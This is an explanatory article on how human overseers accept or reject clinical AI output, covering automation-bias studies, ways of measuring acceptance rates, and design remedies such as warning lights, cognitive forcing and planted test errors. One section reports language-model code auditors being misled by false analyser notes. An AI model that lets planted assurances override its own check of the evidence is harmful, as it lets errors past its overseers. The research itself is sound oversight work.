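A system may fall short of its advertised accuracy and still improve care. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers a commercial model that did worse in two children's emergency departments than its supplier had reported. After it went live, septic children received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. They received antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though that result was borderline, and deaths did not fall significantly. The study compared periods before and after the launch, so other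 changes at the hospitals may explain some of the improvement. The stopping rule should therefore depend on what the hospital needs from the system, not on whether it matches the supplier's figures. If the system fails the rule, the hospital can retrain it or change the threshold, but must then repeat the trial on new patients.

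## Estimating how often human overseers accept wrong output

A system that passes its silent trial will still be wrong about some patients. How many of its errors reach a patient depends on how often the overseer accepts them. Experiments have put this acceptance rate anywhere from about 4% to about 80%. The experiments differed in how skilled the participants were, how hard the advice was to check and which cases the researchers counted.

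### From cockpits to a theory of attention

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who argued that people use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence themselves. In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots flew scenarios in which automated aids failed or gave false warnings. Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. Making some of the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

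In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an explanation based on attention. When several tasks compete, people give less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling, so they miss problems it doesn't report. Commission errors can happen in a similar way, when an overseer looks at a reading that contradicts the machine without taking in what it means. Parasuraman and Manzey found such errors among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice and instructions alone did not prevent them.

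### When checking is worth the time

Inattention isn't the only possible reason for accepting a wrong output. Sometimes it makes sense not to check. Suppose a nurse reviews a system's sepsis assessments. A check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error she doesn't catch costs 60 minutes of work later. If the system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, a check pays when

*p* × 0.8 × 60 > 2,

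which means an error rate above about 4.2%. The table assumes that she checks every case when checking pays and none when it doesn't.

| Error rate | Average time a check saves | Does checking pay? | Uncaught errors, as a share of all cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 minutes | Yes | 2% | 3.2 minutes |
| 4% | 1.9 minutes | No | 4% | 2.4 minutes |
| 2% | 1.0 minute | No | 2% | 1.2 minutes |

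Reducing the error rate from 10% to 2% leaves the number of errors that get through unchanged, and reducing it to 4% doubles that number. The better system still saves time overall. The nurse makes the sensible choice each time, yet she accepts 20% of the system's wrong assessments in the first row and all of them in the other two, so a high acceptance rate does not prove bias.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm an error does. If an uncaught error wastes 600 minutes instead of 60, checking saves time on average at any error rate above about 0.4%. The nurse should then also check the system with the 2% error rate, and its uncaught errors would fall to 0.4% of cases.

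The same arithmetic shows how the rival explanations work. Take the system with a 10% error rate, which the nurse ought to check:

- **Saved effort.** At the end of a long shift, 2 minutes of checking may feel like 5. That is more than the 4.8 minutes a check saves, so she skips it.
- **Misplaced trust.** She believes the error rate is 2%, so checking seems a waste of time.
- **Diffused responsibility.** She expects a doctor to catch 80% of whatever she lets through. An error then seems to cost 12 minutes instead of 60, and a check seems to save only about 1 minute. If the doctor relies on her in the same way, every error gets through.
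- **Poor attention.** She spends the 2 minutes but takes in little, and catches 30% of errors instead of 80%. Uncaught errors then make up 7% of cases.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy, but we can't tell which applies by counting accepted errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits both misplaced trust and reasonable reliance on an aid that is usually right. Special faith in machines may matter less. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

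Reasonable reliance explains the acceptance of wrong output less well when contrary evidence takes no effort to obtain. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments with practising physicians. An AI system classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, although all of them were equally sensitive. The physicians treated a series of patients and struggled to learn that the classification was wrong, even though they received feedback from which they could learn this. They had not skipped a laborious check, because the evidence came to them as they worked. Some delay was still reasonable, since even a careful person would need several patients to tell a wrong label from chance.

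### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

Two smaller studies used different comparisons. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast cases without images. Each resident saw only one version of each case, either with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk or with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*,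 nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which labelled harmless features as aneurysms.

| Task and measure | Comparison | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: correct category | Right suggestion → wrong suggestion | 80% → 20% | 81% → 25% | 82% → 46% |
| Written breast cases: correct next step | Right estimate → wrong estimate | 77% → 45% | no such group | 91% → 89% |
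| Brain scans: rated unremarkable | No AI → false AI mark | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |

Experience helped in all three studies, but by very different amounts. The most experienced mammogram readers still lost 37 percentage points, while the experienced readers of brain scans showed no change, though that result is based on only 30 readings per group.

The mammogram figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, which probably helped. If inexperienced radiologists would have classified 60% of the images correctly on their own, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. If they would have classified only 40% correctly, right suggestions added 40 points and wrong ones took away 20. The brain scan study avoids this problem because it includes readings without AI.

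In the written cases involving malignancy, early-stage residents chose the correct next step 92% of the time when given a sensible estimate and 48% when given a misleading one. Their median confidence in the misleading estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 among advanced residents. The early-stage residents apparently had trouble recognising that the estimates were wrong, so telling them to ignore bad advice would probably not have been enough. However, the patients were invented, and the correct answers came from two radiologists' consensus rather than biopsies.

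These results mostly concern commission errors, but missing output can also mislead people. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study had few readers, and its 60 examinations contained an unusually large number of AI errors. Still, the result suggests that a sepsis system could make nurses less watchful with the patients it doesn't flag.

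### Physicians trained to question AI

Training in the use of AI might protect people from accepting wrong output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

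Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. Consulting the model was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group did so.

The scores average all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, physicians lost about 28 points on them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It also had no untrained group, and as Sánchez points out, the training may have reduced the damage without preventing it.

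### Pathologists who changed their minds

A direct way to look for automation bias is to record a person's own answer first and see whether wrong advice changes it. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the specialists repeated the estimates with predictions from a working AI system. About half the predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

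An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common method of DNA testing. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after a wrong AI prediction, and 29 replaced a wrong answer with a correct one after a correct AI prediction.

The researchers report the 38 reversals as an automation bias rate of 7% of all 560 estimates. That total includes estimates where the AI was right and estimates where the specialist was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among correct judgements that were followed by wrong advice. But people often give a slightly different answer when they repeat a visual estimate. No one repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

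The specialists' estimates became more accurate on average despite these reversals. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The AI could therefore reduce the average error while moving slightly more estimates to the wrong side of 25% than to the right side. The reversals matter as well as the average error when a laboratory uses the estimate to decide whether a sample is suitable for testing.

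Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But the average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI's prediction. If the final estimate is a weighted average,

final = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI prediction,

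then *w* is the weight a person gives the AI. Someone who first estimates 30%, sees a prediction of 50% and settles on 40% has given it a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model that fitted the two weights separately, the specialists gave their own estimate 0.55 and the prediction 0.44. Under time pressure the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

Moving towards advice is often the right thing to do. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight is

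*w* = Var(own error) / (Var(own error) + Var(AI error)).

Two equally reliable sources should each get a weight of 0.5, so a weight of 0.44 isn't excessive by itself. It is more worrying that specialists still moved towards the AI's predictions when those were poor, although they moved less.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

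In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. For wrong advice alone, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets' error rate can therefore be reported as about 4% or 8%, depending on whether rounds with correct advice are included.

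Skill may explain part of the gap between cadets and the public. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, while guessing would give 50%. A person who is guessing loses little by following advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The cadets had also studied the military use of AI, scored higher than the public on questions about AI and took the test three years later, after AI tools had spread widely. Kahn and colleagues think training contributed to the result but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested, while the public switched about as often either way. Trusting a source more because it has been tested would be sensible in practice, but in this experiment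 the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

### When people reject good advice

People can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is likely to be better than the alternative. People may forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's, or feel that they alone will be blamed if they follow its advice. The results can be as serious as those of trusting a system too much. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

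In their own experiment, Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct advice, in about 45% of the easier AI-advised rounds for both groups, far above the rate of automation bias. The figure is probably too high because they counted anyone who did not switch to the correct advice as rejecting it. This appears to include people who already had the right answer, since the number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

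A trial described by Sánchez suggests that people can fail to benefit from good advice. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to the model did not clearly help, but physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked poor questions.

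AI has improved detection in other tasks. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, AI assistance raised the share in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%. These trials measured the combined effect of right and wrong output in real care. Some doctors may have accepted wrong output, but correct output evidently added more detections than wrong output prevented. This may be because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis takes much of the work of making one.

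A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. Overseers who know more than the system can tell which output to reject, but those who know less will sometimes reject correct output and sometimes wrong output.

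### Why the rates differ so much

The same set of results can produce very different rates. In an invented example, nurses judge whether each of 1,000 patients has sepsis, then see a system's answer and make a final decision.

| Nurse's response | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed from the start | 800 | 20 |
| Disagreed, then switched to the system's answer | 84 | 10 |
| Disagreed and kept her own answer | 56 | 30 |
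| Total | 940 | 60 |

Wrong output overturned a correct judgement in 10 cases, which is 1% of all cases, 17% of those in which the system was wrong, and 25% of those in which the system was wrong and the nurse had been right. The nurse and the system made the same mistake about another 20 patients. If these are included, the system's answer became the final decision in 50% of the cases in which it was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is a rate of overturned correct judgements, while the 18.2% for the public in the aircraft test is close to a rate of wrong answers that became final decisions, so the two are not directly comparable.

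The nurses in this example also rejected the system's answer in 56 of the 140 cases in which it could have corrected them. The nurses alone would have made 160 errors and the system alone 60. Together they made 86, which matches the average pattern in the meta-analysis. A hospital that looked only at the 10 correct judgements that were overturned would miss the 84 errors that the system corrected.

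How often overseers accept wrong output also depends on how often the system is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and in the aircraft test about half were. Sánchez notes that the mammogram rate is far above that of systems in clinical use. If inexperienced radiologists misclassify 80% of the images with wrong suggestions, they will make such errors in 24% of all cases when the system is wrong 30% of the time. If the system were wrong 2% of the time, the figure would be 1.6%, provided that they behaved the same way.

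An experiment with many planted errors could understate how often people accept wrong output in practice. A participant who notices that a third of the suggestions are wrong has good reason to check them all, while a nurse whose system has been right for months may have stopped checking. The experiment could also overstate the rate if the researchers chose unusually hard cases or if participants took less care because no patient would be harmed.

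Test sets also often contain too much disease. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how high prevalence affects radiologists, using a test set with one cancer for every healthy examination. In the Swedish screening trial, doctors found cancer in about 1 woman in 200 with the standard method. A reader who expects cancer in every second image may treat both the images and the AI's marks differently.

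Written cases leave out other things an overseer would use. In a hospital, a nurse who doubts an alert can go and look at the patient. *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians' responses to diagnostic advice, had only eight cases, so that enough physicians would finish it. It acknowledges that a web-based test can't reproduce the risk of a real decision or the discussion between colleagues about a patient. An experiment with planted errors can show that wrong advice changes people's answers and which people it affects most, but not how many patients a particular hospital's overseers will fail to protect.

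### How an organisation can measure its own rate

To measure its own rate, an organisation needs four facts about each case in a sample: the overseer's judgement before seeing the output, the output itself, the final decision, and the right answer. It can then fill in a table like the one for the 1,000 patients. For sepsis, clinicians who haven't seen the system's output should determine the right answer from the patient's later records. Otherwise the reviewers may show the bias they are trying to measure.

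Having to record a first judgement before seeing the score may make a nurse think harder than usual and accept fewer errors. The hospital can reduce this effect by asking for a first judgement in only a random sample of cases, though the nurse will still know when a case is in the sample.

Omission errors need a different comparison, because the system produces no alert for the nurse to accept or reject. The silent trial supplies a baseline if no older alert was running at the time. Suppose staff gave timely treatment to 60% of the septic patients the system missed during the trial, but to only 50% of those it missed once the alerts were live. Staff may have come to rely on the alerts, but a change in staffing or patient mix could also explain the drop, so it helps to introduce the alerts on different wards at different times and compare the wards.

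The number of cases required depends on how often the system is wrong. A hospital needs about 62 wrong outputs to estimate an acceptance rate of about 20% to within 10 percentage points, by the same formula as for the silent trial. To find that many, reviewers would have to examine about 620 cases if the system's error rate is 10% and about 3,100 if it is 2%, so the acceptance rate is hardest to measure for the most accurate systems. The hospital needs even more cases if several come from the same nurse, because they provide less information than the same number from different nurses.

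Planting errors can make the work manageable if the hospital keeps them out of live care. *Do as AI say* suggests using a library of curated test cases to show new users a system's strengths and weaknesses, and a hospital could also use the library for measurement. It would put past patients with known outcomes into a practice queue and give some of them the wrong output. If 31 nurses each reviewed 100 cases and 2 of each 100 had wrong output, the hospital would have its 62 errors at a realistic rate. This would still only measure how nurses behave during practice sessions, so the hospital should compare the result with any real errors it finds.

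Many hospitals already record how often staff override alerts, but this override rate can't replace an acceptance rate. About 90% of the London triage model's flags were false, so a nurse who judged every flag correctly would override about 90% of them. A nurse who overrode every flag without looking would have an only slightly higher rate, 100%, but would miss every sick child the model had found.

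## Designing a human check that catches errors

A hospital that has measured how often its nurses accept wrong output can try to lower that rate. It can change when nurses see the output, what appears beside it, what they must do before accepting it, how they practise spotting errors and who is responsible for the result. Several well-known remedies for automation bias have worked in one experiment and failed in another, so the details of each experiment matter.

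### When the overseer sees the output

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A nurse who reads a high sepsis score before examining a patient may notice the fast pulse and pay less attention to signs of recovery. If she examines the patient first, she can compare her own judgement with the score.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared showing physicians an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with the physician's and comment on the differences. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion.

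The gap between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better. But the AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who relied on it were usually right to do so. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order helps people catch more of them.

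The order also changed the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had already received them, and 3% when it went first. Agreement is weak confirmation when the AI has already seen the physician's answer. Suppose a nurse is right about sepsis in 75% of cases, a system is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 67.5% of cases and both wrong in 2.5%, so when they agree, they are right 96% of the time. If the system instead repeats the nurse's view in half the cases, that figure falls to 84%.

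A hospital can prevent this by recording the nurse's judgement where the system can't read it. Risk scores need the same precaution if they use a doctor's own orders as an input, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

### Explanations

Designers often add explanations in the hope that overseers will notice faulty reasoning. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 clinicians in 13 American states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Explanations showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss.

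In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers on harder mazes, but not on easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations took less effort to follow, and when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

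These findings are compatible with Jabbour's. People can check a route through a maze by eye, but a highlighted patch on an X-ray shows only which area influenced the model's output. The clinician still has to decide whether the patch means pneumonia or heart failure, which is most of the original task. Mazes also have one answer that people can verify, so the experiments don't show how often a medical explanation can save that much work.

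In the earlier example of a nurse who reviews sepsis assessments, a 2-minute check saved time on average only if the system was wrong in more than about 4.2% of cases. If a better display cut the check to 30 seconds, that threshold would fall to about 1%. The nurse would then have reason to check a system with a 2% error rate, and uncaught errors would fall from 2% of cases to 0.4%.

A sepsis alert could therefore show the readings that raised the score, each with its time and a link to the record. A nurse could quickly see that a lactate result was two days old. Links would also help expose invented evidence. Bihorac describes one of the planted errors from the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. The patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease, but the AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. It cited an electromyogram,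 a test of muscle activity, which the physicians had never received. If the display had required a link to the record for each finding, the electromyogram would have lacked one.

### A warning light from other models

The same research group then tested a display that warns physicians when a recommendation is doubtful (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic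 reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, explains how the light works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average confidence is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if it is 100%, and orange in between.

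The result is encouraging, although the interval is wide and the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. The score also covers reasoning on all six cases, so it doesn't show how many planted errors physicians accepted.

It is harder to know what happens when both ChatGPT and the light are wrong. The researchers wrote the errors in the trial, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves. In ordinary use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and GPT-5.1 would be rating its own work. Averaging the ratings can also hide one model's low rating. If ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests were 90%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 75% would average about 92% and turn the light orange.

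A warning light that misses many errors could do more harm than good if overseers relax whenever it isn't red. In a hypothetical example, nurses without a light catch 50 of a system's 100 errors. With the light, they catch 80% of the errors it marks red but only 10% of the others. They would then catch fewer than 50 errors in total if the light marked 57 or fewer of them.

| Errors marked red | Caught among those | Caught among the rest | Total caught |
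|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| 57 | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| 40 | 32 | 6 | 38 |

In this example, the light helps only if it marks more than about 57 of the 100 errors. To guard against complacency, Qazi and colleagues kept the usual AI safety warnings on screen even when the light was green. A hospital would still need to test the light on the system's real errors and measure how often staff catch the errors it doesn't mark.

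### Replacing the reviewer with a model

A hospital could have a second model review the system's output instead of a nurse. This would avoid errors from fatigue, but the second model could still give too much weight to another machine's output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied this problem in language models that audit code for security flaws. The models received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

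Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of functions, each pair containing a flawed function and its repaired version. They changed only the notes shown to the model. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. Anyone who read the code carefully could have seen that either kind of note was false.

False assurances did far more damage than false alarms. They lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. With false alarms, it correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions, up from 67%, because the alarm led it to look for the check and find it. This resembles how a nurse might investigate alerts but look less closely at patients who have none.

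The difference appeared again in a replication on seven new models, for which the researchers had fixed the hypothesis in advance. A few models in the study resisted false assurances, but two of these would be of little use as reviewers because they flagged most code as flawed whether or not it was.

Telling the models to distrust the notes did not reliably help. The best instruction raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on one set of functions, but the improvement did not replicate on another. Adding a separate verification step worked better. A model checked each note against the code in its own call, and the auditing model then saw which notes had failed. Accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points on 300 new pairs, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

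The study covers isolated functions in two programming languages, with notes the researchers constructed, so its percentages don't carry over to medicine. It does suggest that when one model reviews another's summary, the reviewing model should verify claims such as "allergies checked" against the patient's record before it judges the rest. Both models may still make the same mistake about the record itself, and this check would not reveal it.

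### Making people think before they accept

A human reviewer can skip the check, so some designs require mental effort before the person can accept an answer. Psychologists call these designs cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient whose replacement would cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

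The researchers compared three forcing designs with ordinary displays that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the first design, participants made their own choice before seeing the suggestion. In the second they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
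| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | no AI | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs together more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than simply waiting. Participants also tended to do worse on the AI's errors when they trusted and liked the system more, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a check works.

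Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that it also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions. The averages in the table imply that forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than about 21% of cases. This rough estimate, based on rounded figures, suggests that forcing suits tasks where the AI's errors are common or unusually harmful.

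A later experiment found no benefit from having physicians form their own view before seeing an AI's answer (Schlicker and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026, summarised in Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*). Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers reduced in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the final stage, those who had formed their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

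The study split only 48 physicians between the two orders, so that gap is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. It was also a laboratory test of one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most systems would. But the result is still evidence against treating a recorded first judgement as a dependable safeguard for clinicians.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Most people can recognise a pile of pasta in a photograph, so making them judge it before they see the machine's advice gives them a good reason to reject bad advice. Heart sounds are harder to classify, and a physician who is unsure of her own answer has little reason to prefer it to the machine's. A hospital could therefore test how well its staff do each task unaided, and require a first judgement on the tasks they do well.

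The heart-sound study also shows that people can correct a system's errors without recognising that the system is broken. In the final stage the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer came from a physician disagreeing with it. Yet only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Someone who sees the results of many decisions together has a better chance of noticing the decline.

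Any required step also uses the overseer's time and patience. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. That makes better use of their time if the AI's errors are in those places.

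### Rehearsing errors

Overseers of an accurate system rarely see it fail, so they get little practice at catching errors. Airport security services have a similar problem, so they use software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was artificial. Screeners stay alert for something they might otherwise never see, and managers learn how many of the inserted weapons screeners miss.

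Neely recommends the same approach for AI oversight. An organisation would add known errors to the work its reviewers see, measure how many they catch and set thresholds at which a decision must pass from the machine to a person. He argues for this without a trial to show that it reduces real errors.

Planted errors can make checking seem worthwhile. The nurse in the earlier example needs 2 minutes for a check that catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error wastes 60 minutes. If the system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, checking them all takes more time than it saves. Adding 30 planted errors raises the error rate to 50 in 1,030, or 4.9%, which is above the break-even rate of 4.2%. If she minds missing a planted error as much as a real one, she now has reason to check every case, which would reduce uncaught real errors from 20 to 4.

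To achieve that improvement, she spends about 34 hours on checks and catches 16 real errors, or roughly 129 minutes per error. The hospital should spend that time only if an uncaught error does more harm than the 60 minutes of extra work in the example. It could also focus the planted errors and the checks on the outputs that could do the most harm.

Planted errors are more dangerous in hospitals than in airports. An imaginary weapon delays a passenger briefly, but a false sepsis alert on a real patient could lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and hiding a true alert to test for omission errors would be indefensible. Planted cases therefore belong in the practice queue described earlier. They should also look like the system's real mistakes, because if reviewers learn to recognise planted errors by their crudeness, their catch rate will make the check seem better than it is.

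### Who answers for the result

Holding people accountable for errors may not make them check more carefully. In the simulator study described earlier, making airline pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. Accountability can even discourage overseers from rejecting wrong output. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers found such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

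Suppose a doctor expects three times as much blame for wrongly overriding the system as for wrongly following it. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the system is wrong, her expected blame is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for overriding it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following it. She can therefore protect herself by following output she believes is probably wrong. Overriding is safer for her only when she is more than 75% sure that the system is wrong.

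Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* explains that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an overseer who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term refers to the part of a car that is built to absorb the force of a crash.

A hospital can reduce this pressure by holding people responsible for what they control. Its managers choose the system, the alert threshold and the time allowed for each check, so they should answer for those choices. The nurse should answer for how she used the evidence and time she had. If she overrides an alert and records a reason that a colleague can check, the hospital should judge the reason by what she knew at the time. That policy would not bind a court, but the record could help her defend the decision.

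### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (which the Act calls automation bias), override its output and stop it. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, adds that a hospital must assign qualified staff to each high-risk system and give them the authority to deactivate it if necessary.

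Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand, since even the physicians in Pakistan who had trained to question AI did worse when its recommendations were flawed. Article 14 sets no limit on the share of errors that overseers may miss. The compliance guide recommends "explainability dashboards" to counter this bias, but the Jabbour study gives hospitals reason to test whether a dashboard helps before relying on it.

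These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that European safety law already covers, such as medical devices, according to *The National Law Review*'s "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

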